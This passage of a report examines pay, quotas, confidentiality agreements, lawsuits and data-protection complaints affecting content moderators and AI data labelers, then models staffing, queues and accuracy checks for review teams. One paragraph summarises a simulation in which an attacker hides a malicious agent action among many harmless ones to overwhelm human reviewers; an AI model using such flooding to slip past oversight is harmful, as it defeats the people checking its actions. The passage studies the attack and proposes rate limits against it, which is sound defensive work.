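The best recent evidence on terms comes from three reports. Aapti Institute's report combines existing research with interviews and consultations involving labour organisers, researchers, journalists and former moderators. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. These reports are good evidence that certain practices exist but weaker evidence of how common they are, because workers with complaints may be more willing to speak to a campaign group or union.

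Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of Equidem's findings, says that 42 of the 113 workers were employed by contractors for Meta, 24 by contractors for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and 17 by contractors for OpenAI. Workers in Colombia and Kenya said they had 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases per shift. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes. The 7 to 12 seconds may apply only to the fastest queues, or only to the decision itself. Even if moderators spread 1,000 cases over an eight-hour shift, they would have about 29 seconds for each.

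These targets are hard to ignore because the bonuses tied to them could make up as much as 70% of a worker's total pay. One man in Ghana said his made up 72%. If $210 of a moderator's usual $300 a month is a bonus, missing her target could leave her with $90. Equidem recommends limiting bonuses to 25% of total pay, which would put $75 of the $300 at risk.

Some employers also demand 98% or 99% accuracy, according to Aapti Institute, and workers who fall short may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours. If harmful cases were rare, a moderator could meet such a target by approving everything, so it doesn't guarantee careful review. Employers usually measure accuracy by comparing a moderator's decisions with an auditor's, so moderators also have a reason to give the answer they expect from the auditor, even when they think it's wrong.

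In the Philippines, some employers cancel a whole team's days off if one member misses a target. This gives colleagues a reason to pressure anyone who slows down after seeing something terrible, when they most need support. Aapti Institute took this example and several of its bonus figures from Equidem's report, so the two reports don't independently confirm these points.

Pay is lowest in poorer countries. Aapti Institute cites hourly wages of $1.50 and $2 there, often on contracts of less than six months. In Kenya, some employers set contracts to end just before workers would qualify for regular employment benefits. A worker on such a contract has little security if she refuses distressing material, because her employer can let the contract expire instead of dismissing her.

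The American data workers surveyed earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The hourly figure overstates what they earned for their time, because 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour. More than half of those with an official time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for.

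The companies dispute parts of this account. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Meta told Equidem that it takes support for reviewers seriously and requires its contractors to provide trained practitioners on site 24 hours a day. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. OpenAI's own investigation isn't independent, but Equidem's findings are also hard for outsiders to check because its interviews were anonymous.

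### Confidentiality and counselling

Meta's statement and the workers' complaints could both be true, because a counsellor may be in the building all day while the moderators have no time to see her. Some workers Equidem interviewed said supervisors had threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week. In Indonesia, wellness breaks counted against productivity or workers had to make up the time with unpaid overtime, according to Aapti Institute's consultations.

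Confidentiality agreements can stop workers from getting help elsewhere. Companies have legitimate reasons to use them, since moderators may see private messages and labelers may see unreleased products. But participants in Aapti Institute's African consultations said managers often interpreted these agreements as a ban on even informal conversations about distress. Workers said their employers also discouraged them from discussing traumatic material with colleagues. This is worrying because Gauthier and colleagues found worse symptoms among moderators who had told fewer people about their work, though this may be partly because moderators with worse symptoms tell fewer people.

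The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that many agreements include harsh penalties for speaking out. A worker can tell her doctor that she watches videos of child abuse, or tell a labour inspector how many she watches per shift, without revealing a user's name. Employers could therefore protect users and products just as well with an agreement that expressly allows workers to describe the kind of material, the quota and their symptoms to doctors, lawyers, unions and inspectors.

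### Sama and OpenAI

The best-known dispute over AI labeling concerns work that Sama, a contractor with a large office in Nairobi, did for OpenAI. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had signed contracts with Sama in late 2021 worth about $200,000. About three dozen workers labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such text out of its training data and ChatGPT's answers.

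OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. According to *Time*, the labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama said the labelers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits and the staff who managed and checked the work. Contractors in the United States who helped develop ChatGPT earned about $15 an hour.

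Sama and the workers also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long, which would take most people at least four minutes to read.

The four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They could attend sessions with wellness counsellors but said these sessions were rare and unhelpful. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests to see a counsellor alone. Sama replied that workers could have individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. It also said it had set no productivity targets, and that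 Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some of the images were illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect images of child sexual abuse and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama said OpenAI had sent additional instructions referring to some illegal categories after the pilot began.

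Nobody outside Sama and OpenAI can easily settle the dispute over workload, although it should only take a count of the passages each person labeled per shift. Sama would have known that number, and OpenAI could have required Sama to report it. OpenAI may well have believed that the workers were getting individual counselling. But a developer that sends a contractor descriptions of child abuse should check that the workers' protections exist, particularly when it is paying the contractor to provide them.

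### Can workers sue the client?

Facebook's settlement with its American moderators shows how much a client can change for workers it does not employ directly. In 2018, Selena Scola sued the company in California, saying she had developed PTSD after moderating its content through a staffing firm, and other moderators joined the case. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 people who had worked for its contractors in four states. Each was due at least $1,000, with more for people who had a diagnosis and up to $50,000 for those who could prove other damage. The average was about $4,600 per person before legal fees.

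Facebook also had to ensure that its American contractors offered a weekly individual session with a licensed counselor, monthly group sessions, and an appointment within a day for anyone in crisis. The contractors had to screen applicants for resilience and tell moderators how to report violations. Facebook agreed to introduce tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white by default. The moderators still had quotas, and the terms didn't apply to moderators in other countries or to people who labeled training data.

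Kenyan moderators have spent years establishing that they can sue the client at all. In 2022, Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama, which had employed him to moderate Facebook posts, over his working conditions and his dismissal after he tried to organise a union. According to Aapti Institute, 43 moderators sued over mass dismissals the following year, alleging that they had lost their jobs for trying to form a union and that another contractor had then blacklisted them. The number of claimants later passed 100, according to Altiorem. According to medical reports in the case, more than 140 of them had PTSD, though people who join a lawsuit over trauma aren't representative of all moderators.

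Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it wasn't based there and hadn't employed the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument and let the claims proceed, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. For Motaung, settling jurisdiction alone had taken more than two years, a long time for someone who has lost his income and may need treatment.

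Kenya's government could close the legal route that the judges opened. Aapti Institute reports that a 2024 proposal to amend the country's business laws would protect technology companies from liability for labour and human rights violations by their contractors. A moderator could still win a case against the contractor, but the contractor may have less money than the technology company and may have set the quota to satisfy that company.

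Moderators elsewhere have brought similar complaints. In Ghana, about 150 people who worked for Meta's contractors have raised claims over their working conditions, inadequate mental health support and unfair dismissal. Colombia's labour ministry has investigated reports of traumatic conditions at Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. The ministry can demand an employer's records without waiting for an injured worker to find a lawyer, which gives an investigation a large advantage over a lawsuit.

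Fewer cases concern AI training. In January 2025, workers on the Outlier platform sued its owner, Scale AI, in a federal court in California. They said that reviewing and writing disturbing prompts without adequate protection had harmed them psychologically. Scale AI said that it warned workers about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and gave them access to wellness programmes. The case is important for freelance red-teamers because the alleged harm comes from writing disturbing material as well as seeing it.

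### When trauma counts as a work injury

If a worker's illness counts as a work injury, she can often get compensation without proving that her employer was at fault. Altiorem notes that a Spanish court has recognised a moderator's psychological trauma as a work injury. In Spain, sick pay for a work injury starts sooner and is initially higher than for an ordinary illness, so the classification helps even a worker who never sues for damages. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but moderators can cite it as a precedent.

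Even with such a law, a labeler may have trouble proving her case. Her employer can point to earlier depression or a car accident as the cause, and she probably has no record of her health before the job. Her symptoms may also appear more than six months after she last saw the material, when a worker on a five-month contract will already have left. An employer could make these claims easier to judge by recording each worker's exposure, as hospitals record the radiation doses of their X-ray staff.

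India, which has a very large outsourcing industry, offers these workers much less protection. Experts who spoke to Aapti Institute said employers there rarely recognise mental health as an occupational concern. They also said platform workers are widely misclassified as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum wages and employee benefits. India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, recognises platform workers and allows for schemes to give them benefits such as accident insurance. But the Code doesn't make them employees or limit how much disturbing material anyone may have to view.

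A law could also require employers to get a worker's consent again before moving them to more disturbing material. Raina Singh's employer didn't do this, and such a law would have helped her whether or not she could prove an injury.

### What freelancers can do with data protection law

People without an employer may still have rights over their personal data. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts, rank answers and do similar tasks for companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

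noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the Paris research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Workers also have to submit identity documents and face videos, and noyb says the company repeats these checks without explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb also found tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.

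Scale AI rejected the claims as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and that workers know about and consent to these practices. On some projects, a separate tool records screen activity, but workers choose to use it and switch it on themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

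Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely, and European regulators doubt that workers can do so if they would lose paid work by refusing. Scale AI may have a better defence than consent for its identity checks, because some people rent or sell accounts on platforms like Outlier, and a client may need to know who is handling its confidential data. Regulators would have to decide whether the company could prevent fraud with less tracking.

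Four workers also asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none received an answer. This allegation should be easier to check. The GDPR normally gives companies one month to reply, or three in complicated cases, so all the deadlines had passed by October. Workers could use such data to show how long they waited for tasks, how often the platform rejected their work and how much time they spent on disturbing material.

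DiPLab also found that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours without a break would have under five minutes for each task. If the task is to compare two long answers about a medical problem, the bonus gives workers a financial incentive to skip the reading. noyb has asked the regulators to examine how the platform assigns work, but the GDPR mainly governs the use of personal data and doesn't set a minimum wage or a maximum number of tasks.

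Enforcement may also be difficult because Scale AI has no base in the EU, as Rijo notes. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but a regulator can't easily collect a fine from a company without European offices or assets. Any fine would go to the state, so a worker who wanted compensation would have to bring a separate claim.

### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the lack of an employer. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs a freelancer's work, the law will presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. As an employee, she gains rights such as the minimum wage and paid leave.

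The directive also limits management by software. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must assess whether their automated systems create psychological and social risks for the workers they employ, and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on them. A bonus for completing 200 tasks in a day might be a good test of the ban on undue pressure.

People who do small online tasks helped to campaign for the directive. According to *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, a panel of them presented their grievances at a forum in the European Parliament in February 2024, and other platform workers' groups then included their demands in the wider campaign. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) describes how the EU has become a model for other countries by giving rights to people whose work is organised by a "platform", but many reviewers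 don't work through one. The table shows how the main EU rules apply to different kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer in the EU | Employment law | Platform Work Directive | Data protection rights at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator on an outsourcing firm's payroll | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Freelance labeler or red-teamer on a website | Only if she counts as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Official or clinician who checks AI output | Yes | No | Yes |
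| User who approves an agent's actions at home | No | No | No, only as a customer |

The table covers only people who work in the EU, so a Kenyan who moderates German posts from Nairobi gets no employment rights from the directive. An international standard could apply in Kenya. In 2025, delegates to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, decided in favour of a binding convention on platform work, with final negotiations due in June 2026. They intended it to cover online work as well as jobs such as driving. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a standard for platforms may do little for moderators employed by outsourcing firms. Equidem wants the ILO to recognise data work as high-risk, which would cover both platform workers and outsourcing firms' employees.

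### What unions ask for

Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame, then work a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats with strangers. He told 404 Media that he developed insomnia and PTSD and that the work damaged his marriage. The association is also writing model contracts and codes of conduct, according to Aapti Institute. A labeler could compare her contract with a model contract before signing, which would help even if no court enforced the codes.

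In the Philippines, the BPO Industry Employees Network wants health and safety rules, more secure jobs and a minimum wage for the whole sector, which would prevent one contractor from winning work by paying less than the others. The network says workers who organise risk being labelled political threats.

These demands mostly concern pay and treatment, but some would also improve review. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recommends that employers explain their targets and let moderators challenge unreasonable ones. If a moderator can say that 30 seconds is too short for a particular kind of video, her employer learns something that accuracy scores may not show.

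A collective agreement is usually easier to enforce than a code of conduct. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union negotiated one with Accenture, a Google contractor. It guarantees remote work and at least six weeks' severance pay, and bans invasive digital monitoring. The agreement doesn't bind Google, which could still give the work to another firm when its contract with Accenture ends. Aapti Institute argues that short contracts, scattered workers and the threat of dismissal make such agreements especially hard to reach in poorer countries.

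### Would stricter rules move the work elsewhere?

Governments have a reason to fear that companies will leave. After the Kenyan moderators sued, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, and Kenyan workers lost their jobs. Conditions in Ghana were even worse, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Outsourcing also makes up 3.5% of Colombia's economic output, according to Altiorem's summary, and a government that depends on these jobs may hesitate to investigate the companies that provide them.

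The argument is strongest for simple tasks that anyone can do online. A platform can move image labeling to another country within days, and it owes freelancers no notice or severance pay that would slow the move. A country that raised its own minimum rate for such tasks could lose many of them.

Moderation that depends on language and local knowledge is harder to move, because a company can't easily find people in Ghana who understand Colombian slang or Filipino politics. Moving the work also doesn't necessarily end a company's legal trouble, since moderators in Ghana have now raised claims of their own. The American survey is further evidence that companies don't send all their work to the cheapest place. If they did, few data workers in the United States would still earn $15 an hour when Kenyans have done similar work for less than $2.

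Better terms may also cost the client less than a comparison of wages suggests. If OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for a labeler who earned $2, doubling her pay would have added $2, or 16%, to the price. Another dollar an hour for counselling and paid breaks would have brought the increase to 24%. A supplier could lose a contract over that increase if its rivals didn't improve their terms too, but the increase is small compared with the gap between Kenyan and American wages. Countries that compete for this work would therefore do better to raise their standards together.

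A rule that binds the client still applies when the client moves the work to another country. If Facebook's 2020 settlement had covered every moderator of its content, moving the work from Nairobi to Accra would not have removed the right to a weekly counselling session. Since 2017, a French law of this general kind has required very large French companies to identify and prevent serious human rights abuses by their subsidiaries and subcontractors abroad. Teleperformance is one of these companies, so one of its moderators in Bogotá may be able to rely on the law. She would need evidence of her quota and of what she had to watch, but many confidentiality agreements forbid moderators to discuss either.

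## How can one plan limit both review load and exposure?

A lower quota or a daily limit on graphic material helps moderators only if their employer has enough staff to do the work within those limits. The employer needs to calculate how many people it needs for attentive review and how many it needs to keep each person's exposure within the limit, then hire for the larger number.

### A staffing example

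In an illustrative example, a service sends 12,000 items a day to people who spend an average of one minute on each, for a total of 200 hours of work. Graphic items make up 30% of the total and take 60 hours. The service assumes that a person can review carefully for five hours a day and limits graphic material to one of those hours.

The attention limit requires 200 ÷ 5 = 40 people and the exposure limit requires 60 ÷ 1 = 60, so the service needs 60. If it had only 40, each person would spend an hour and a half a day on graphic material. Sixty people would each review for three hours and 20 minutes a day in total, which leaves time for training and breaks.

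The service could blur images by default and group near-identical ones, so that a reviewer looks closely at only one image per group. If this halves the time people spend looking at graphic material, 30 people would be enough to meet the exposure limit, but the attention limit would still require 40. This assumes that each item still takes a minute to review and that the image is visible for only part of that time. The evidence that blurring protects moderators is mixed, so the service should measure how long people keep images unblurred before it plans for fewer than 60 reviewers.

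The choice of limit matters a great deal. Without blurring, the same service would need:

| Daily limit on graphic material | People the limit requires | People the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 120 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 40 |

The last row uses YouTube's limit, which covered its part-time moderators, according to Huddleston (2018). Under that limit, the service in this example would not need to hire anyone. It could even give all the graphic material to 15 people, who would each review it for four hours a day.

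All these numbers are for staff at work on a given day. If one in ten is usually ill or on leave, the service needs about 67 employees to have 60 present.

### Why a fully used team falls behind

Forty people who each review for five hours a day provide 200 hours, enough for exactly 12,000 items, but they can't keep up with an average of 12,000 items a day if the number varies. Suppose 11,000 items arrive on Monday, 13,000 on Tuesday, 13,000 on Wednesday, 11,000 on Thursday and 12,000 on Friday. The team ends the week with 1,000 items waiting because it can't use Monday's spare time to review items that arrive on Tuesday.

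Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here, ρ is the share of available hours that the work takes up, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. A few very long cases raise c and lengthen everyone's wait, even if the average review still takes one minute. The first factor equals the hours of work divided by the spare hours, and it rises steeply as the spare hours run out.

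| People | Hours available | Share in use (ρ) | ρ/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 67% | 2 |
| 50 | 250 | 80% | 4 |
| 44 | 220 | 91% | 10 |
| 41 | 205 | 98% | 40 |
| 40 | 200 | 100% | no limit |

The formula treats the team as a single reviewer, so items would wait less than it predicts if 40 people shared one queue. But if work arrives irregularly, a team of any size needs some spare capacity to keep waits stable.

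Facebook built a simulator to find problems with changes to its moderators' assignments before making them. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal to give reviewers in Texas one more queue. It would have raised their work by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available. In the simulation, the average time from an item's arrival to a decision rose from about three minutes to more than 22.

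The plan needs spare capacity for exposure too. The team of 60 has 100 spare hours of attention each day, but its 60 hours of graphic material use up the whole exposure limit. If 70 hours arrive one day, ten have to wait, even though reviewers have time for other material. To keep use of both attention and exposure at or below 80%, the service would need 50 people for attention and 75 for exposure, so the team would need 75 people. If blurring and grouping halve the graphic time, exposure requires only 38 people, so a team of 50 is enough.

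### Why a higher quota is a poor remedy

Suppose the service hires only 40 people, who can handle 12,000 items a day, and the volume rises by 10% to 13,200. The backlog grows by 1,200 items a day and reaches 12,000 after ten days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where losses could be high, uses Little's law to calculate the delay. The average wait is the backlog divided by the number of items the team handles per day, so the wait is one day after ten days and five days after 50 days.

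If a manager responds by raising the quota from 300 items per person to 330, the team may not save any time. Reviewers then have about 55 seconds for each item, which seems to save the 20 hours a day that the team was short. But if hurrying causes 120 more mistakes a day that come back as complaints or appeals (less than one per 100 items), and each takes ten minutes to correct, the corrections use up all 20 hours.

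Bartolucci and Vivo include this returning work in their model. They find that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its output and correcting missed errors takes less human time than doing the task by hand. In their model, a long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each one they check. They derived this mathematically and didn't observe any reviewers, but it fits what happened at the software company where developers approved twice as much code without comment as the volume grew.

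Mistakes that never return to the queue are harder to notice. If a hurried moderator approves a harmful video, the queue gets shorter, but the video harms the people who watch it. The higher quota also raises the number of graphic items each moderator sees from 90 to 99 a day, while their recorded hours stay the same.

A higher quota isn't always a mistake. If reviewers' catch rate stays the same at the faster pace, the old quota was probably too low. The service has to measure the catch rate to know this, because it can't tell from a shorter backlog.

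### What to do when there are too many cases

A news event can double the number of violent videos overnight. The service should decide beforehand how to handle cases that have to wait. Otherwise, a shift manager will have to decide under pressure, and the easiest option will be to raise reviewers' quotas.

If the possible harm is severe or hard to undo, the case should stay on hold until a person has reviewed it. For example, the service would hold an AI agent's payment or hide a suspected video of a killing. Holds also delay innocent people. If 15% of held posts are harmful, the other 85% are legitimate, so the service should hold only the most serious categories and tell users that their post is waiting. It can let milder cases through and check a random sample later.

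The service can also slow the flow of new cases. An agent could stop starting tasks while 20 approvals are waiting, and a video site could limit how much a new account uploads in an hour. These limits also help against deliberate overload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. The numbers depend on the paper's assumed fatigue curve, but a limit on each account or agent would make this kind of attack harder however quickly reviewers tire.

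When overload lasts for weeks, the organisation should use the system for fewer tasks. A video site could suspend livestreams in a language that only two of its moderators speak, and a benefits office could stop using AI for disputed claims. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, says people must be able to switch off a high-risk system immediately, and mentions a continuity plan to restore the service the system supports. The benefits office's plan should include staff who can decide claims without AI, because otherwise families will still have to wait.

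*Flow-by-Flow* shows that if demand keeps growing and review capacity doesn't, people must review a shrinking share of cases to keep the backlog bounded. If demand grows by 50% a year, a team that can review every case today will review 67% of cases in one year and 30% in three. Managers can hire, slow the growth or accept less review, but they should make that choice openly.

Software can allow more errors to reduce review load without anyone noticing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that asks a person when it can't settle on a single answer. When reviewers are short of time, it raises its own permitted error rate, for example from 5% to 8%, and asks less often. More people then receive wrong decisions, so someone responsible for those people should set the highest error rate the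 system may use.

If reviewers always take the most urgent case first, the least urgent cases may never get a decision. Makhijani and colleagues tested ranking cases by the chance that each is urgent plus a bonus for the time it has waited. A larger bonus led to fewer missed deadlines but slower decisions on urgent cases.

The *Draft consolidated version of U2U code* from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, covers services where users share content. It recommends that large or multi-risk services set targets for both speed and accuracy. It also recommends that they prioritise content by how many people might see it, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is to be illegal, and that they plan their staffing with sudden surges in mind. Ofcom gives no figures for these recommendations. Its measures on targets, priorities and staffing don't cover moderators' exposure, so a company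 could follow them all and still have the same few people watch violent videos all day.

### How to check the plan

No single measure can tell a manager whether the plan protects both accuracy and health.

| Measure | What it helps to find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | A low or falling catch rate | Kinds of harm that nobody planted |
| Blind second reviews | Doubtful decisions on real cases | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
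| Time per case | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the case | Slow but careless reviews |
| Reversals on appeal | Wrong removals that users challenged | Wrong approvals, and mistakes nobody appealed |
| Confidential symptom surveys | Rising symptoms across the team | The cause of the symptoms |

Airports have used seeded cases for decades. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes X-ray machines that show artificial threats during normal baggage screening. The screener gets a message when she finds or misses an artificial threat, or raises an alarm at an ordinary bag. However, screeners may learn to recognise artificial images instead of real weapons. A moderation service can reduce this problem by reusing real posts on which several experts have agreed.

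Suppose the service has 50 reviewers and adds 120 harmful seeded cases a day, equal to 1% of the queue. That is 2,400 cases over 20 working days. If reviewers catch 80% of them, the margin of error for the team's catch rate is under two percentage points. But each reviewer sees only 48 of these cases, so the margin for one reviewer is about 11 points. A reviewer who scores 72% this month may therefore be as good as a colleague who scores 88%.

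Seeded cases are therefore much better for testing the workload than for ranking people. The service could compare reviewers' accuracy in the first and fourth hours of review, using about 600 seeded cases in each. A fall from 80% to 70% would be clear evidence that four hours is too long, but a difference of less than about five points could be chance.

In a blind second review, a colleague judges a random 5% of decisions without seeing the first reviewer's choice, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements. In the example, the second reviews take ten hours a day.

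Review times need similar care, because an average of one minute could mean that half the cases took 10 seconds and the other half took 110. Very short reviews are a reason to look at those cases again, but some of the cases may have been easy.

An independent clinician or researcher should run the symptom survey and give managers only group results. The manager of a four-person team could probably guess who reported nightmares, so results from small teams should be combined. People should be surveyed before their first shift, at regular intervals and after they leave. In a team of 50, a rise from 10 to 13 people above the clinical cut-off could easily be chance, but all 13 may need help, so whoever runs the survey should offer each of them a confidential appointment.

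Catch rates and symptoms can indicate different remedies. If catch rates fall late in the day while symptoms stay stable, reviewers probably need fewer hours of review. If symptoms rise while catch rates don't change, they may need less graphic material.

### What a clean sample proves

The service also needs to check the items its reviewers have cleared. Suppose a second person checks a random 3,000 of 100,000 cleared items and finds nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule from the invoice example, the service can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the cleared items are harmful. If the true share were 0.1%, a random sample this size would contain no harmful items only about 5% of the time.

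A rate of 0.1% still allows about 100 harmful items among the 100,000. That may be acceptable for rude comments, but not for videos of child abuse. To lower the limit to ten harmful items, the service would need a sample of 30,000 with no harmful items, which would take 500 hours to check at a minute each. For the most serious harms, it may be better to have two people review every item in the category.

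The calculation also assumes that the person checking the sample misses nothing. If she catches only 80% of harmful items, the limit rises to about 125 in 100,000. If she finds one harmful item, the limit rises to about 160 in 100,000, even if she misses nothing.

### When the goals conflict

Checking accuracy can expose reviewers to more graphic material. If all 120 daily seeded cases are graphic and take a minute each, they add two hours of exposure a day, or 2.4 minutes for each of the 50 reviewers. The service should count this time towards the one-hour limit. Milder seeded cases, such as threats in text, avoid the added exposure, but the service still needs some graphic ones because a reviewer who spots written threats may miss signs of abuse in a video.

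The conflict is worst for material that software has identified as child sexual abuse. Ofcom recommends that human moderators review "an appropriate proportion" of these matches, giving priority to likely mistakes, and that services keep records of the results. It doesn't set a percentage. If moderators found no mistakes in a sample of 3,000 matches, the service could show that fewer than 0.1% were wrong, but at a minute each, people would have to look at this material for 50 hours. A sample of 300 with no mistakes would take five hours and could show that fewer than 1% were wrong. The service should have a good reason for wanting the extra certainty before it asks people to spend another 45 hours looking at this material.

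Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) suggest an approach that requires less human review of intimate images shared without consent. If nobody has verified an image's digital fingerprint, the service should review the first match. It may then remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology, though people should still check some of them.

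Rotation spreads exposure but can reduce expertise. If 12 items a day involve a rare kind of extremist propaganda and the service shares them among 60 people, each sees about one a week and may never learn the symbols. Six specialists would see two a day each and get much more practice. But the service needs to calculate specialists' exposure separately. If only four people can judge six hours of graphic propaganda a day, they each see an hour and a half of it, whatever the team's average is. The service would have to train two more or hold some of the cases.

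Monitoring can also turn into surveillance. Makhijani and colleagues mention estimating when reviewers are inactive from a lack of mouse or keyboard activity, which helps with planning because paid hours overstate the time available for review. But a moderator who looks away for two minutes after a terrible video would also count as inactive, and she may not look away next time if her manager sees that figure.

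The service can plan staffing from team totals without giving managers a record of each person's pauses. A trainer could discuss individual seeded cases with reviewers in private and let them dispute answers they think are wrong. After six months, each reviewer's margin of error falls to about five points, which is precise enough to identify who needs retraining without tracking mouse movements.

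### Which numbers have evidence behind them?

Some of the numbers in a plan like this follow from mathematics, while others are customs or guesses.

| Number | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work must stay below 100% of capacity | Well established | Queueing theory, for irregular arrivals |
| No harmful items in 3,000 means a rate below about 0.1% | Well established | Probability, if the sample is random and the checker misses nothing |
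| 80% use | A choice | Theory shows that spare time shortens waits, but the right amount depends on the deadline |
| Safest share of agent actions to escalate, 64–72% | Modelled | *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes how reviewers tire |
| 20 minutes of X-ray screening at a time | Convention | An EU precaution |
| Four hours of disturbing video a day | Convention | YouTube's announcement |
| Five hours of review, one of it graphic | Illustrative | Chosen for the staffing example |

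A conventional limit can still be worth having until there is better evidence, if the employer enforces it. According to the encyclopedia article *YouTube moderation*, a former moderator alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that she regularly had to exceed the company's four-hour limit. A log of the minutes each person spends viewing graphic material, which that person can check, would make such a dispute easier to settle.

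A company can fairly quickly find a reasonable limit on daily review hours to maintain attention. It could randomly assign 25 reviewers to four hours of review a day and 25 to five, then compare their catch rates after a month. With 1,200 seeded cases in each group, a difference of more than about three percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test would provide very little evidence about the effects of exposure. If five of 25 people in one group and eight of 25 in the other had symptoms above the cut-off, the difference could easily be chance, and a month may be too short for illness to appear. Companies would have to pool confidential health data from many more moderators over several years to find out whether one hour of graphic material a day is safer than two.
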